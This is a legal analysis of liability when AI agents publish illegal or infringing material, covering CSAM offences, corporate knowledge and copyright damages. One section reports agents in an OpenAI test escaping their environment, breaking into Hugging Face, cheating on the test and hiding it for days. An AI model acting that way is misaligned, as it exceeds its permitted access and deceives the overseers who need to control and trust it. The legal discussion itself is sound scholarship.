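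Failing to read an agent's log does not by itself make an owner wilfully blind. Most people do not read logs, and an owner who expects pictures of bicycles is not skipping the log to avoid confirming a belief that the content is illegal. Wilful blindness would apply more easily to someone who believes that a source is full of CSAM and chooses an agent that keeps no records, much as Pentalpha chose to copy a fryer without patent markings.

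### Intimate images

Suppose the agent had also copied a private nude photograph of a racing cyclist, which a former partner had leaked. The criminal offence in the Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, applies to anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable adult in certain circumstances. For a real photograph, prosecutors must prove that:

- the publisher knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody took or obtained the picture;
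- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

If the image is a realistic fake, such as one generated by AI, prosecutors must prove lack of consent instead of the first element. The maximum sentence is two years if the image shows an adult. If it shows a minor, the maximum is three years, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire.

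The words "reasonably should have known" set a standard close to negligence, but only for how the picture came about. Publication must still be knowing. If courts read "knowingly" as they did in *X-Citement Video*, an owner who does not know that the archive contains a nude photograph has not committed this crime. An owner who has seen it is in a much weaker position. An unreasonable assumption that the cyclist had posed for publication does not protect that owner, nor does a lack of malice if the cyclist suffered harm.

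### When software does the distributing

Courts dealt with automatic distribution long before AI agents, in prosecutions of people who used file-sharing programs. Kazaa, a popular one in the early 2000s, stored each user's downloads in a shared folder. Other users could copy anything in that folder whenever its owner was online with the program open.

In the Tenth Circuit case *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a federal agent had downloaded CSAM from Shaffer's shared folder. Shaffer argued that he had not "distributed" anything, because he had only left the files where others could take them. The judges disagreed and compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who distributes fuel even if no staff member touches a pump. They also quoted an earlier decision, *United States v. Gunderson*, in which the defendant had argued that his computer traded files automatically. That court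 found this irrelevant because Gunderson was "the person who programmed his computer to trade files in this manner".

The Eighth Circuit went further in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. It reasoned that sharing is the whole purpose of a file-sharing program, so a court may infer that a user shared files knowingly unless there is concrete evidence of ignorance. In *United States v. Sewell*, according to an article from the National District Attorneys Association (NDAA), the same court treated the network's index of available files as a directory that showed others what a user's folder held, and upheld a conviction for publishing a notice that offered CSAM.

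These cases make it hard for the shop owner to argue that the agent, rather than the owner, put the archive online, because the owner asked for it to be published. The *Gunderson* reasoning would also cover an agent that downloads through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer normally uploads pieces of a file to strangers while still downloading the rest. An owner who knows this and chooses BitTorrent has set up the sharing.

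But Kazaa automated only the delivery, and its users chose the files. The Tenth Circuit noted that putting anything in the shared folder took a conscious effort. Shaffer had admitted to investigators that he knowingly downloaded about 100 films and 20 photographs of child abuse. He kept them in the shared folder partly because Kazaa gave him reward points when others copied them, and he sometimes left his computer on while he was at work so that they could. He could have moved the files or switched sharing off. The shop owner also left a control unused, such as a setting that requires approval before publication, but Shaffer knew what he was leaving open to others. An agent also selects the files, so a court can infer from the owner's use of it that the owner meant to publish something, but not that the owner knew what a particular picture showed.

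### The English defence for unseen images

In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it. Distribution includes exposing an image for other people to acquire, which fairly describes putting it on a public web page.

Section 1(4)(b) of the Act protects a person who never saw the pictures, did not know that they were indecent and had no "cause to suspect" that they were. The defendant has to prove this on the balance of probabilities (that it is more likely than not). The defence covers distributing or showing the pictures, and possessing them with a view to either, but not making them. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 contains an equivalent defence for simple possession.

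Because this defence exists, prosecutors in a distribution case need to prove only that the defendant distributed the images deliberately, as the criminal law professor Alisdair Gillespie explains in *The Fault Requirement of Indecent Photographs of Children*. If they also had to prove that the defendant knew what the images showed, the defence would have no purpose.

Possession works in a similar way. In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), the defendant said that he had received unsolicited videos through WhatsApp and had not known what the relevant ones contained. The Court of Appeal held that nobody can be guilty over material of which they were "genuinely totally unaware". But a person does possess a file if they can open it and know of either the file or a package that includes it, even if they don't know about each image. The shop owner knows about the collection the agent has built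 up and is able to open any part of it, so the owner probably possesses the CSAM image and must rely on the statutory defence.

Making an image requires more knowledge. English courts treat downloading as making, because it creates a new file, and the defence in section 1(4)(b) is not available. Prosecutors must prove a deliberate act by someone who knew that the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent photograph of a child. According to *Indecent Images*, by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, *R v Harrison* applied this rule to a defendant who had visited lawful pornography sites that opened illegal pictures in pop-up windows. The court held that he, not the web designer, had made those pictures, but the jury had to be sure that he knew about the pop-ups and knew that they were likely to include illegal images. This is probably the closest English parallel to an agent's downloads.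 A person who sends an agent through adult sites known for illegal images could be guilty of making any that it saves, but a person who sends it to look for bicycles could not.

The meaning of "cause to suspect" is less clear. Gillespie reads it as subjective, so an owner who honestly suspects nothing has the defence even if a reasonable person would have been suspicious. But the words refer to a cause, not to actual suspicion. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court read the similar phrase "reasonable cause to suspect" in a terrorism-funding offence as objective. If judges took the same view here, an owner who overlooked an obvious warning would lose the defence.

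The defence is also unavailable to anyone who has seen the picture. Gillespie points out that this includes an owner who honestly mistook the child for an adult.

### Where recklessness is enough

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to use a telecommunications service to access, send or publish child abuse material. The prosecution must prove that the person acted intentionally, but need only prove that they were reckless about whether the material was child abuse material. LEAP Legal Software records this rule in its note on a 2011 decision of the New South Wales District Court. That decision was made under a section that Parliament has since replaced with a similar one. A person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk that the material is child abuse material and, given what they know, taking that risk is unjustifiable.

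The prosecution must still prove that the defendant was actually aware of the risk. An Australian shop owner who saw no risk is not guilty and does not have to prove ignorance. English law may therefore be harsher than Australian law on an innocent owner with poor records. Australian law is harsher than American law on an owner who sends an agent to a notorious file dump, hoping it finds nothing illegal, because awareness of the risk can replace knowledge.

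### Five versions of the shop owner

The owner in the original example had no warning, so they had no knowledge under American law and were not reckless under Australian law. In England the owner would have to raise the unseen-image defence, which is supported by the owner's instruction, its ordinary subject and the unopened files.

It would change little if the owner had read that agents make mistakes and sometimes fetch the wrong things. Knowing this is far from believing that the archive probably contains CSAM, and it gives the owner little cause to suspect these particular pictures. A risk that exists whenever anyone uses an agent is also unlikely to be "substantial" in the Australian sense. The owner's knowledge of the places the agent visits matters much more. The Random Darknet Shopper's makers, for instance, knew that their bot was choosing from a market full of contraband.

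The position is different when the owner receives a **specific alert**, such as an email from the subscription company reporting that one file matches a list of known abuse images and giving its location. An owner who reads this and does nothing has an obvious cause to suspect, and would find it very hard to deny being aware of a substantial risk. An American prosecutor would argue that the owner believed it highly probable that the file was illegal. The second part of the *Global-Tech* test might still be contested, because leaving a link unclicked is not clearly a "deliberate action". Deleting the message or blocking further alerts would be stronger evidence of one. If the email went to a junk folder and the owner never saw it, the owner had no knowledge, and it is unclear whether an unread message counts as a cause to suspect under the English defence. A vague notice that "some items need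 review" would be much weaker evidence than a precise one.

When an owner has switched off a filter, the reason and timing are critical. Someone who disabled it at the outset because it kept rejecting paintings of nudes may have been careless, but did not believe the agent would find CSAM. Someone who disabled it an hour after it reported two suspected abuse images, and told the agent to carry on with the same source, looks wilfully blind. An owner who knew a source was risky and removed the filter to save time falls between the two. That owner was reckless, which can lead to a conviction in Australia but does not amount to knowledge in the United States.

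The last owner did not know about the image when it was uploaded, but later **finds it and leaves it there**. From then on, the owner knowingly possesses it under the law of all three countries. The owner can no longer plead ignorance as a defence to the English offence of showing the image. In the United States, *Shaffer* suggests that each further download by a visitor could count as knowing distribution, since the owner now knows what the site offers.

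### What the owner must do on discovery

American federal law imposes no general duty on private individuals to report CSAM, although online services do have reporting duties. Section 2252A(d) still gives people who find it a strong reason to act. It provides a defence for a person who possessed fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to the images. In the meantime, the person must not keep an image or let anyone else see it. The wording is awkward because someone who reports an image has to leave it available for the police without "retaining" it.

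The defendant has to prove this defence, and it applies only to charges of possessing an image or accessing one with intent to view it. The shop owner has one image and could qualify, but could not if the agent had saved three from the same collection, however quickly the owner reported them. On a charge of receiving or distributing, the owner has to rely on not having known, and a prompt report is good evidence of that.

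The safest course is to stop the agent, take the archive offline and contact the police or a national reporting hotline, such as the CyberTipline in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The owner should not open the image again, copy it or send it to anyone, including the subscription company. Destroying the image immediately would satisfy one branch of the American defence, but might remove evidence supporting the owner's account. The owner should keep the agent's log unless it contains copies of the image. If it does, the police need to decide what happens to it.

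A person who means well can still be convicted of distributing illegal content, as the English Court of Appeal case *William & Ors v R* (2021) shows. Jennifer Hodge received an abuse video from her partner and forwarded it to 17 people, with a message hoping that the abuser would get life in prison. One recipient was her sister, Novlett Williams, a senior police officer. The prosecution accepted that Hodge had no sexual interest in the video, but a jury convicted her of distributing it, and she received a community order with 100 hours of unpaid work. Williams, who did not report the video, received 200 hours for possessing it.

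English law has other defences for people who handle such images, but an agent's owner may struggle to use them. One protects a person who received an image without any request "made by him or on his behalf" and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A court could well treat the agent's download as a request on the owner's behalf. Another protects a person who had a legitimate reason to possess the image, which could include reporting it promptly. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) and the police have also agreed a memorandum on how to treat people who report images, because fear of prosecution would discourage reports. Gillespie notes that once a person knows what a file contains, each further viewing, even to check it, can count as making a new image.

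### Proving ignorance

Defendants have long blamed software for illegal files on their computers, and sometimes they are right. In 2008 Massachusetts prosecutors dropped a case against Michael Fiola, a state employee, after forensic examiners found that malicious software had been fetching the CSAM on his work laptop. An agent's owner may find it easier to show that software was responsible, since the agent's log often records which instruction it was following, where it found each file and when it uploaded it. Access records may also show whether anyone signed in and opened the files.

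Such records can also rebut the defence. In the Williams case, experts agreed that nothing showed she had played the video, but they established that its first frame, itself indecent, had been clearly visible on her phone for 12 seconds. Within a minute of opening the conversation she had tried to ring her sister, and she then sent a message asking her to call. She said she had never registered the picture. The trial judge told the jury that a person does not necessarily see everything visible on a screen, but the jury did not believe her. The shop owner, who opened the archive's front page, would face the same difficulty if a thumbnail of the CSAM image appeared there.

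In *Okoro*, it was impossible to tell whether the defendant had ever played the relevant video, but it was in a password-protected part of his phone, where a user had to select files and then press "import". The jury rejected his explanation that he had put it there by mistake. For an agent, comparable evidence would include the owner's instructions, changes to filters and approval settings, and any alerts the owner opened. An instruction such as "don't tell me what is in the folder" could be more damaging to the owner than the folder's access records.

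American federal rules bar an expert from giving an opinion on whether a criminal defendant had the required mental state. Shaffer wanted an expert to testify that the layout of his files suggested he had been looking for pornography in general, not CSAM in particular. The trial judge excluded this testimony under the rule, and the Tenth Circuit agreed. An expert could therefore explain that the log contains no sign of a human opening the image, but could not tell the jury that the owner was unaware of it. Prosecutors can still use expert testimony about what people in the defendant's position usually know. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court let an expert testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because the expert had not said whether this particular courier knew. A prosecutor might offer similar evidence about people who run agents on certain kinds of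 site, if anyone can produce reliable data on them.

### Civil claims that depend on the crime

The child in the image, who may now be an adult, could also sue. Section 2252A(f) lets anyone aggrieved by conduct that the section prohibits bring a civil claim. A court can order the defendant to stop, and can award compensation, punitive damages and legal costs. Section 2255 lets victims of the offences it lists recover either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000.

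Neither claim requires a conviction, and the claimant has to prove the facts only on the balance of probabilities. The claimant must still prove that the defendant committed the prohibited act with the required mental element. An owner who never knew about the image is not liable under these provisions, even if a more careful person would have found it. An owner who ignored a precise alert might be acquitted because the jury had a reasonable doubt about wilful blindness, and still lose the civil case on the same evidence.

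## When companies and developers can be guilty of a crime

The subscription company ran the agent that put the CSAM image on the bicycle shop's website, and the developer supplied the model behind it. Unlike the agent, both companies are legal persons, so American and British prosecutors can charge them. When a crime requires knowledge, courts look for it in the people who work for the company, because a company has no mind of its own, and so far no one at either company has seen the image.

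### How a company acquires a guilty mind

American federal courts apply a criminal version of respondeat superior. If an employee, even a quite junior one, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the employer, the employee's act and state of mind count as the company's. The Supreme Court accepted this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after an assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. The railway objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court answered that companies carried on most modern business, and that immunity would remove the only effective means of controlling them. The statute in that case expressly attributed employees' acts to the railway, but lower courts have since applied the rule to federal crimes generally.

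Some courts also combine what different employees know when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other judges are wary of this approach, and in a 2010 civil fraud case the D.C. Circuit refused to find guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts known to different people in a company.

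British law traditionally treated only the people who directed a company as its mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop manager had failed to notice that a supermarket was out of washing powder at the advertised price. The House of Lords held that the manager's fault was not Tesco's, because the manager did not direct the company. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this rule for fraud, bribery and other listed economic crimes. It makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits one of them while acting within the manager's actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business. CSAM offences were not on the list, but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the senior manager rule to all crimes.

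If the subscription company leaves the image online after it has been identified, the company's criminal liability depends on who or what identified it.

| Who or what identified the image | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| A junior moderator, who says nothing so as not to lose the customer | Company probably guilty | Not guilty on the moderator's knowledge alone |
| The head of content safety, who does the same | Company probably guilty | Company probably guilty |
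| Two employees: one knows which collection the agent copied, the other knows that this collection contains the image | Depends on whether the court pools knowledge | Probably not guilty |
| An automatic filter, whose alert no human reads | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty, but the company may have to prove its ignorance |

### When only the agent processed the file

The prosecutor's case is even weaker in the original archive example, because there was no filter or alert. Pooling employees' knowledge does not help when none of them knew about the file. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* reaches the same conclusion about a small trading firm whose AI agent trades while the human traders are away. The firm's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, which the software cannot supply.

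A prosecutor could point out that the shop owner ran one task with a tiny chance of picking up CSAM, while the subscription company runs millions and may be practically certain that some customer's storage contains it. But the charge would concern a particular image, and general awareness that such files exist somewhere is probably not knowledge of that one. Wilful blindness requires a belief that a fact is highly probable, and the company does not believe it highly probable that any particular archive contains CSAM. The position changes if managers believe that a queue of unread alerts is full of genuine matches and order staff not to open it.

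The company is in a weaker position in England, because it would have to prove the unseen-image defence. It is unclear whose ignorance would count, or whether the company's experience with other customers' agents could give it cause to suspect that the images were indecent. If the company is guilty, a director can also be convicted under the Protection of Children Act if their consent, connivance or neglect led to the offence. A director's neglect is not enough if the company has committed no offence.

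### Blameless actors and accomplices

Under the long-standing doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses a blameless actor to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it personally. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a young child found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison had not reached the baby as she planned. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they or another person did it directly.

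An owner who sends an agent to collect CSAM would therefore be guilty even though the agent has no guilty mind, whether a court called the agent an innocent actor or simply a tool. But the doctrine requires a guilty person behind the innocent actor, so it can't be used to convict the shop owner, who is also blameless.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a longer chain, in which an agent hires people through freelance platforms. An agent could, for example, pay a freelancer to upload a sealed folder. If the freelancer does not know what it contains, the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind, and the owner asked only for a website, then nobody in the chain has the knowledge the crime requires.

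Aiding and abetting covers people who help or encourage another's crime. In English law, as Krook explains, an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal. American law is similar, and in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court required the accomplice to know of the crime in advance. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent to a shop has no such knowledge. A second obstacle is that someone else must usually have committed the crime. English courts have sometimes convicted an accomplice when the person who did the act lacked a guilty mind, but only because the accomplice had one.

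### A German study of AI providers

The most detailed analysis of when an AI provider might be an accomplice to a CSAM offence comes from Germany. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars to assess invented cases. The two pairs worked separately and then settled their differences. German criminal law applies only to human beings, so the potential defendant was the individual legally responsible for the AI model, such as a company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher.

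In the baseline case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately uses it to create realistic CSAM. The provider took up-to-date measures to prevent this during training, but has no control over the model after the download. The study then changes one feature at a time, such as who last modified the model, whether it runs as an online service, what its terms of use forbid and whether users can share the results.

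The user is the main offender in all these cases. The provider may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only with intent, for which *dolus eventualis* (accepting a possible result) is enough. Much therefore depends on what the provider's conduct reveals about its attitude to the risk:

- **Countermeasures.** State-of-the-art moderation makes a conviction unlikely if it reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated moderation may indicate that the provider consciously accepted the risk.
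- **Timing.** The safeguards must be up to date when the user gains access. For a downloaded model that means the moment of download, but for an online service it means every request.
- **Terms of use.** A clause forbidding CSAM gives no protection, and a prosecutor can use it to show that the provider foresaw the danger.
- **Later modification.** If a third party alters the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever altered it last.

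A ban in the terms of use shows that the provider thought about CSAM, but *dolus eventualis* also requires accepting the risk, and a provider that enforces its ban has a good argument that it did not. An unenforced ban is more damaging. In the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* (2026), Steffen Herbold, who led the research, applied a similar test to X's chatbot Grok, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs. He doubted that restricting access to paying customers was enough when the protections were so easy to get around.

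Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and they accept that other German lawyers might disagree. They cite one precedent for prosecuting the provider of a new technology. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached CSAM through its internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

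These findings apply only partly to the bicycle archive, because the study assumes a user who wants CSAM. German law recognises aiding and abetting only where the main offender acts intentionally. The shop owner did not, so the subscription company's managers cannot be guilty of aiding the owner. A prosecutor would have to treat a manager as the main offender, perhaps as someone who used another person to commit the crime, and would still have to prove that the manager accepted the risk. Failure to compare downloads with lists of known abuse images would be some evidence of this. It would be weaker evidence than in the study's cases, because lax moderation may attract customers to an image generator, but an agent service does not attract customers by saving abuse images they don't want.

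The findings about storage apply better here because they do not depend on what the user intended. A provider that learns of CSAM on its servers must remove or block it without delay. If someone at the subscription company finds the image and leaves it in the owner's account, that person risks criminal liability even though the owner is innocent.

### The British offence for image generators

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or file, including an AI tool, made or adapted for creating CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors do not have to find a user who produced an image and prove that the supplier meant to help.

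Because of the words "made or adapted", the offence covers a model that someone has trained further on abuse images, but not a general image model merely because a user could misuse it. An agent built to search the web and publish what it finds is even further from the definition. The offence therefore does not cover the bicycle archive, where the image already existed and nobody designed the software to look for it.

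### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest recent example of a crime without an obvious criminal is a hacking case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Gone Rogue*, a commentary from the law firm Ballard Spahr, says no human had directly instructed them to do so (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony given to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September by Chris Painter, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. He added that the agents had cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it. If people had done this, a prosecutor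 would use the concealment as evidence of guilty minds.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified to the same subcommittee that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson, 2026).

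The case is much harder to bring with the original words restored. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors using the CFAA to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. *Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on who had accessed the website, but here, even if OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access.

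Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says an agent might do what the law would punish if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that recent California and New York statutes on advanced AI refer to models doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These statutes describe the conduct without assigning guilt for it.

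Weil's statement is too broad if it includes civil claims. Ohm told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The gap is widest in criminal law, where it affects CSAM in the same way as hacking. A person who looked at the image and then published it would be guilty, but in this case no person had looked at it.

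The gap may narrow as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argued to Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it had not known they might. After several such cases, he thinks, another would be at least "knowing". But the earlier cases probably show less than that. A company that knows its agents sometimes do something, and runs them anyway without good reason, is reckless, but it does not necessarily know that they are doing it on a particular day. That difference matters for American CSAM offences and the CFAA. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger in Australia, where recklessness about the nature of the material is enough.

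### Inferring fault from the system's design

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look for evidence of human fault in how an AI system works. The system's goals would substitute for the defendant's intent, its ability to predict consequences would substitute for the defendant's foresight, and its safety features would show what standard of care its makers applied. The court would then draw a graph connecting the developer, anyone who modified the model, the deployer, the user and the agents, and use it to divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

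Holding companies and developers criminally liable is partly meant to keep blame from falling on whoever was closest to the accident. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In the archive case, this method would produce useful evidence. The agent's goal was to publish as much relevant material as it could find. It could analyse pictures well enough to caption them, yet nothing in its design made it check for known abuse images or ask before uploading. A court could reasonably conclude that the companies behind it had been careless, but not that anyone knew about the image, because a missing filter is equally consistent with ignorance. If judges treated poor design as proof of knowledge, they would turn a crime that requires knowledge into one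 that requires only negligence, which is a decision for legislatures. The method is more convincing in civil cases, or where internal documents show that engineers proposed a filter and managers rejected it.

### Treating a system's information as the company's knowledge

Another proposal, from Mihailis Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), is that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers store and intending what its automated systems decide. Diamantis borrows the philosophical idea that a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on. Without such a rule, a company could escape liability by replacing employees with software, because only the employees' knowledge counts against it.

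This argument is strong where software has taken over work that used to give employees knowledge of the content. If a human moderator at the subscription company had labelled the image as probable CSAM, an American court could have attributed that knowledge to the company. It is hard to see why the company should be treated more leniently because a program applied the same label.

The rule is hard to limit. A file on a server contains all the information needed to recognise it, so a company that "knew" everything it stored would be guilty as soon as the agent saved the image. The rule could cover only files that a system has actually classified as illegal, but companies could then avoid it by running no classifier. A legislature would have to add a duty to check, and liability would then depend mostly on that duty. The rule also suits companies better than individuals, because treating the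 shop owner as knowing what is in an unread log could send them to prison for a fact they never knew.

### Punishing the AI, and the objection from blame

If no human is guilty, the law could still try to punish the AI system. The argument for doing so starts from the fact that the law already convicts companies, which do not have minds either. A conviction might express public condemnation of what happened to the child in the image, and might influence how developers build later systems. Krook finds this option unsatisfying, mainly because it would be impractical. A court could order an agent's deletion, but the developer would bear the loss, and a regulator could impose the same loss without a trial. Making the agent a legal person would also let a company blame the agent and avoid a criminal record.

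The deeper objection to almost every attempt to fill the gap is that a criminal conviction implies that someone deserves blame, so it is unjust to convict anyone when no person chose to do wrong or knowingly took a risk. The harm to the victim does not make an unsuspecting shop owner blameworthy. Krook's own proposals include strict criminal liability for users when a risk is common knowledge. Most people know that agents sometimes fetch the wrong files, so courts could convict the shop owner under a broad version of that rule.

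Criminal law can already punish people without proof of a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rat-contaminated food in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. But his fine was $250, and the offence carried little of the stigma of a conviction involving child sexual abuse material. The case is therefore a much stronger precedent for modest penalties against companies than for imprisoning individuals.

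A better approach is to look for fault in earlier decisions. Managers who release an agent after repeated warnings that it saves abuse images have made a blameworthy choice, even if they never learn about a particular file. The British offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud offer a model. A company charged with one of them can defend itself by proving that it had proper preventive procedures. Lawmakers would have to rewrite these offences to cover agents, because they apply only when a person associated with the company has committed the underlying crime.

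Others would make companies pay rather than punish them. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, but according to Liu, only for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. That would not cover the photographers, the mechanic, or a child when an agent has republished an image of their abuse.

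## Copyright and defamation, where ignorance is a weaker defence

Nobody at the bicycle shop, the subscription company or the developer has looked at the forty copyrighted works or the article about the mechanic. That would probably defeat a criminal charge over them, but the photographers, the writers and the mechanic can bring civil claims, in which the defendant's knowledge matters much less. A copyright owner does not have to prove that the defendant knew anything. The mechanic has to prove at least carelessness in the United States, but may not have to in England.

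### Who makes the copy

American copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly display or perform their works. A person who does any of these things without permission infringes directly, even if they thought the work was free to use. Courts still require "volitional conduct", which means that the defendant, and not merely an automatic system, made the copy. This requirement is closer to causation than to a state of mind, so someone who deliberately photocopies a page satisfies it without knowing that the page is under copyright.

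The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted writings by the movement's founder to an online discussion group. Netcom connected Erlich's bulletin board to the internet, and its computers automatically stored and forwarded his posts, as they did everyone's. A federal judge in California held that Netcom had not directly infringed, even though the copies were on its machines, because it had only run a system that someone else used to make them. Otherwise, every server that relayed the posts would have infringed too.

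In the Cablevision case (2008), the Second Circuit held that customers of the company's remote video recorder made the copies. It compared Cablevision to a shop with self-service photocopiers, and saw a significant difference between asking an employee to make a copy and commanding a machine that automatically obeys. The court also noted that Cablevision chose the channels but not the programmes, so it had less control over what customers copied than a video-on-demand service does. It left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else had made it.

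An agent does not fit neatly on either side of that line. Like Cablevision's customers, the shop owner gave a command to software, but the customers named the programme they wanted, while the owner gave only a subject and let the agent choose. That is more like sending an employee to the library to photocopy anything useful.

### When the agent picks the file

Mukherjee and Chang argue that this gap can protect the user. In their example, someone asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that harvest large amounts of copyrighted material. They think the request is too general, and too remote from the copying, to count as a volitional act.

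The argument fits their example better than it fits the archive. An agent can write a market report without reproducing anybody's work, but the shop owner asked for images and articles to publish, so the task itself was copying. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit looked for evidence that a defendant had selected the material, instigated the copying, or exercised some control beyond the general running of a website. Any one of these can be enough, and the owner instigated the copying. The owner could reply that they wanted only lawful copies, but that is a point about knowledge, which direct infringement does not require.

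The photographers could also argue that the subscription company selected the works, because its software picked them. In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a Supreme Court case about a television streaming service, Justice Scalia wrote that a video-on-demand service differs from a copy shop because it chooses the content. By that reasoning, a company whose agent chooses the files also looks less like a copy shop. The company would answer that its software responds to each customer's request, much as a search engine does, and that no employee chose anything. Design details would matter, such as whether the company decided which collections the agent searches first, or set it to save full-size pictures when links would have been enough.

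The developer is further from the copying, and receives nothing if the model runs on someone else's computer. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, those servers receive each photograph the agent captions. Cablevision's system also stored fragments of programmes in temporary memory, for no more than 1.2 seconds, and the Second Circuit decided that this was too brief to count as copying. A developer could rely on that ruling if it deleted the pictures almost at once, but not if it kept them for weeks.

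Several parties can infringe the same work, so the company can still be liable even if a court finds that the owner made the copies. The owner's best remaining defence may be fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. A shop that publishes whole photographs to attract customers does not have a strong fair use defence.

### What forty works could cost

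A successful claimant can ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Copyright Act lets a court award as little as $200 if the infringer proves that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were infringing.

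| Finding | Each work | Forty works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, minimum | $200 | $8,000 |
| Ordinary infringement, minimum | $750 | $30,000 |
| Ordinary infringement, maximum | $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| Wilful infringement, maximum | $150,000 | $6 million |

So ignorance can reduce the damages but does not remove liability, and even the reduction is harder to get than it looks. In *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010), a young woman who had shared 37 songs as a teenager said she had thought the file-sharing program worked like internet radio. The trial judge awarded $200 a song. The Fifth Circuit raised this to $750 because the Copyright Act rules out the innocence argument for anyone who had access to published copies carrying a copyright notice, as the CDs sold in stores did. Justice Alito, who wanted the Supreme Court to hear the case, pointed out that a person who downloads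 a file never sees the CD. The shop owner could make a similar objection, since many web pages print a copyright notice at the foot, but the agent processed those pages and the owner never saw them.

Wilful infringement requires knowledge or reckless disregard of the copyright owner's rights. An unread archive is weak evidence of either, but a photographer's letter that the agent's owner ignored is much stronger evidence.

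The total for the archive would probably be well below the maximum. Judges and juries can choose any figure within the range, and statutory damages are generally available only for works registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement began. Many old photographs and magazine articles will not qualify. Pictures that all come from one book may count as a single work. Owners of unregistered works can still claim their actual loss, but for an old photograph that may be no more than a modest licence fee.

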